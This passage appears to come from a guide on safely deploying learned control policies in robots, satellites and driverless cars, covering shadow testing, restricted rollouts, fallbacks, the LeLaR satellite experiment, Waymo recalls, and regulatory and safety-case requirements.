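The first stage can be shadow operation, in which the policy receives live sensor data in a real building and chooses actions, but a person or an older controller drives the robot. The developer can measure how often the inputs look unfamiliar and how many false alarms occur in a full day, without putting anyone at risk.

Shadow operation can't show what would have happened if the policy had acted. If the policy would have turned left and the operator turned right, the recording doesn't contain the left-hand corridor. Waymo (2026) describes the same limitation in simulators that replay recorded traffic, where other cars don't react to what the tested car does. Waymo uses simulations in which the other cars do react, partly to test rare events before its own cars encounter them on the road.

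In the next stage, the policy acts under restricted conditions, such as one floor, low speed and a person nearby. Favarò and colleagues describe limits on a new release's total mileage, how that mileage is divided among cities, and how quickly the release reaches the fleet. A cap on use limits the expected harm even when the catastrophe rate is uncertain. If the upper bound on that rate is 0.1% per delivery and the robot makes at most 500 deliveries in this stage, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.5. The developer should relax one restriction at a time, and only if the results match the predictions.

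Every alarm needs a planned response and a fallback that works from wherever the robot might be. The developer should test the fallback by triggering it on ramps, in lift doorways and with the network disconnected. If alarms come in time for 90% of dangers and the fallback then works 95% of the time, they prevent about 86% of catastrophes. That cuts the catastrophe rate by a factor of about seven, so the policy still has to be fairly safe without the alarms and fallback.

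### A learned controller in orbit

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployment that followed many of these steps. The team used PPO to train a policy entirely in simulation to turn a 4.2 kg satellite called InnoCube by speeding up and slowing down three internal wheels. The policy first controlled the satellite on October 30, 2025.

The team ran the first tests live while the satellite was in contact with the ground, with each contact lasting at most about 12 minutes. Later tests without live supervision could last no more than 15 minutes. The team also limited the speed of the wheels and how fast it could change, and later relaxed both limits.

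A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's measurements with fixed limits. If the satellite turned faster than 20° per second, for example, the program would switch the policy off and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it. Idling is safe for this satellite because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles.

The team had tightened the safety limits after the original training, so the policy had never learned to stay below 20° per second. It still completed its first manoeuvre. The team then retrained it with a penalty for exceeding 10° per second, to leave a margin.

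In orbit, the wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, a delay the simulator didn't model. The retrained policy still brought the satellite to within 1° of its target on every axis in all 13 manoeuvres of two test series. The satellite's standard controller did this in 5 of 13, although its designers hadn't aimed for such precision. In the first series, the policy took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation.

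Even if the 13 manoeuvres were independent, 13 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 21%. The main reasons for letting the policy act were the limits, the monitor and the harmless fallback.

### Retesting after updates

A policy needs new tests even if it is retrained on the same data. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies the safety of a dataset before training, but notes that only running the trained policy can show that a particular training run went wrong. After each update, the developer should repeat the random tests in new environments, retest every known failure and start again with a restricted release.

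Waymo's record shows why a fix needs its own tests. Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate program in the car checks the planned path, and an updated version goes on the road only after a safety review. Some of its cars still drove past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, describes software that could prioritize not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped for the bus, which risked a catastrophe to avoid a minor failure.

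Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17, 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents that happened there in January 2026, after the recall.

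Developers can also respond to a failure by shrinking the operating domain. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could drive and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA.

### What the rules require

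For driverless cars in the United States, some of these steps are legal requirements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve the operating domain before deployment. Waymo filed a statement and map of the domain that the department approved on November 21, 2025. Federal rules require a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it and describe the remedy, even if the remedy is only a software update.

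Voluntary standards cover more of the process. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety cases to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as its worked example. The planned next step is to demonstrate the method on a physical robot, including how to produce evidence when training takes place in simulation.

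None of this gives a developer a target failure rate. Favarò and colleagues leave numerical targets out of their criteria and write that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures of risk to use. Until they do, the developer has to choose the limits and justify them to the people who will share a building with the robot.
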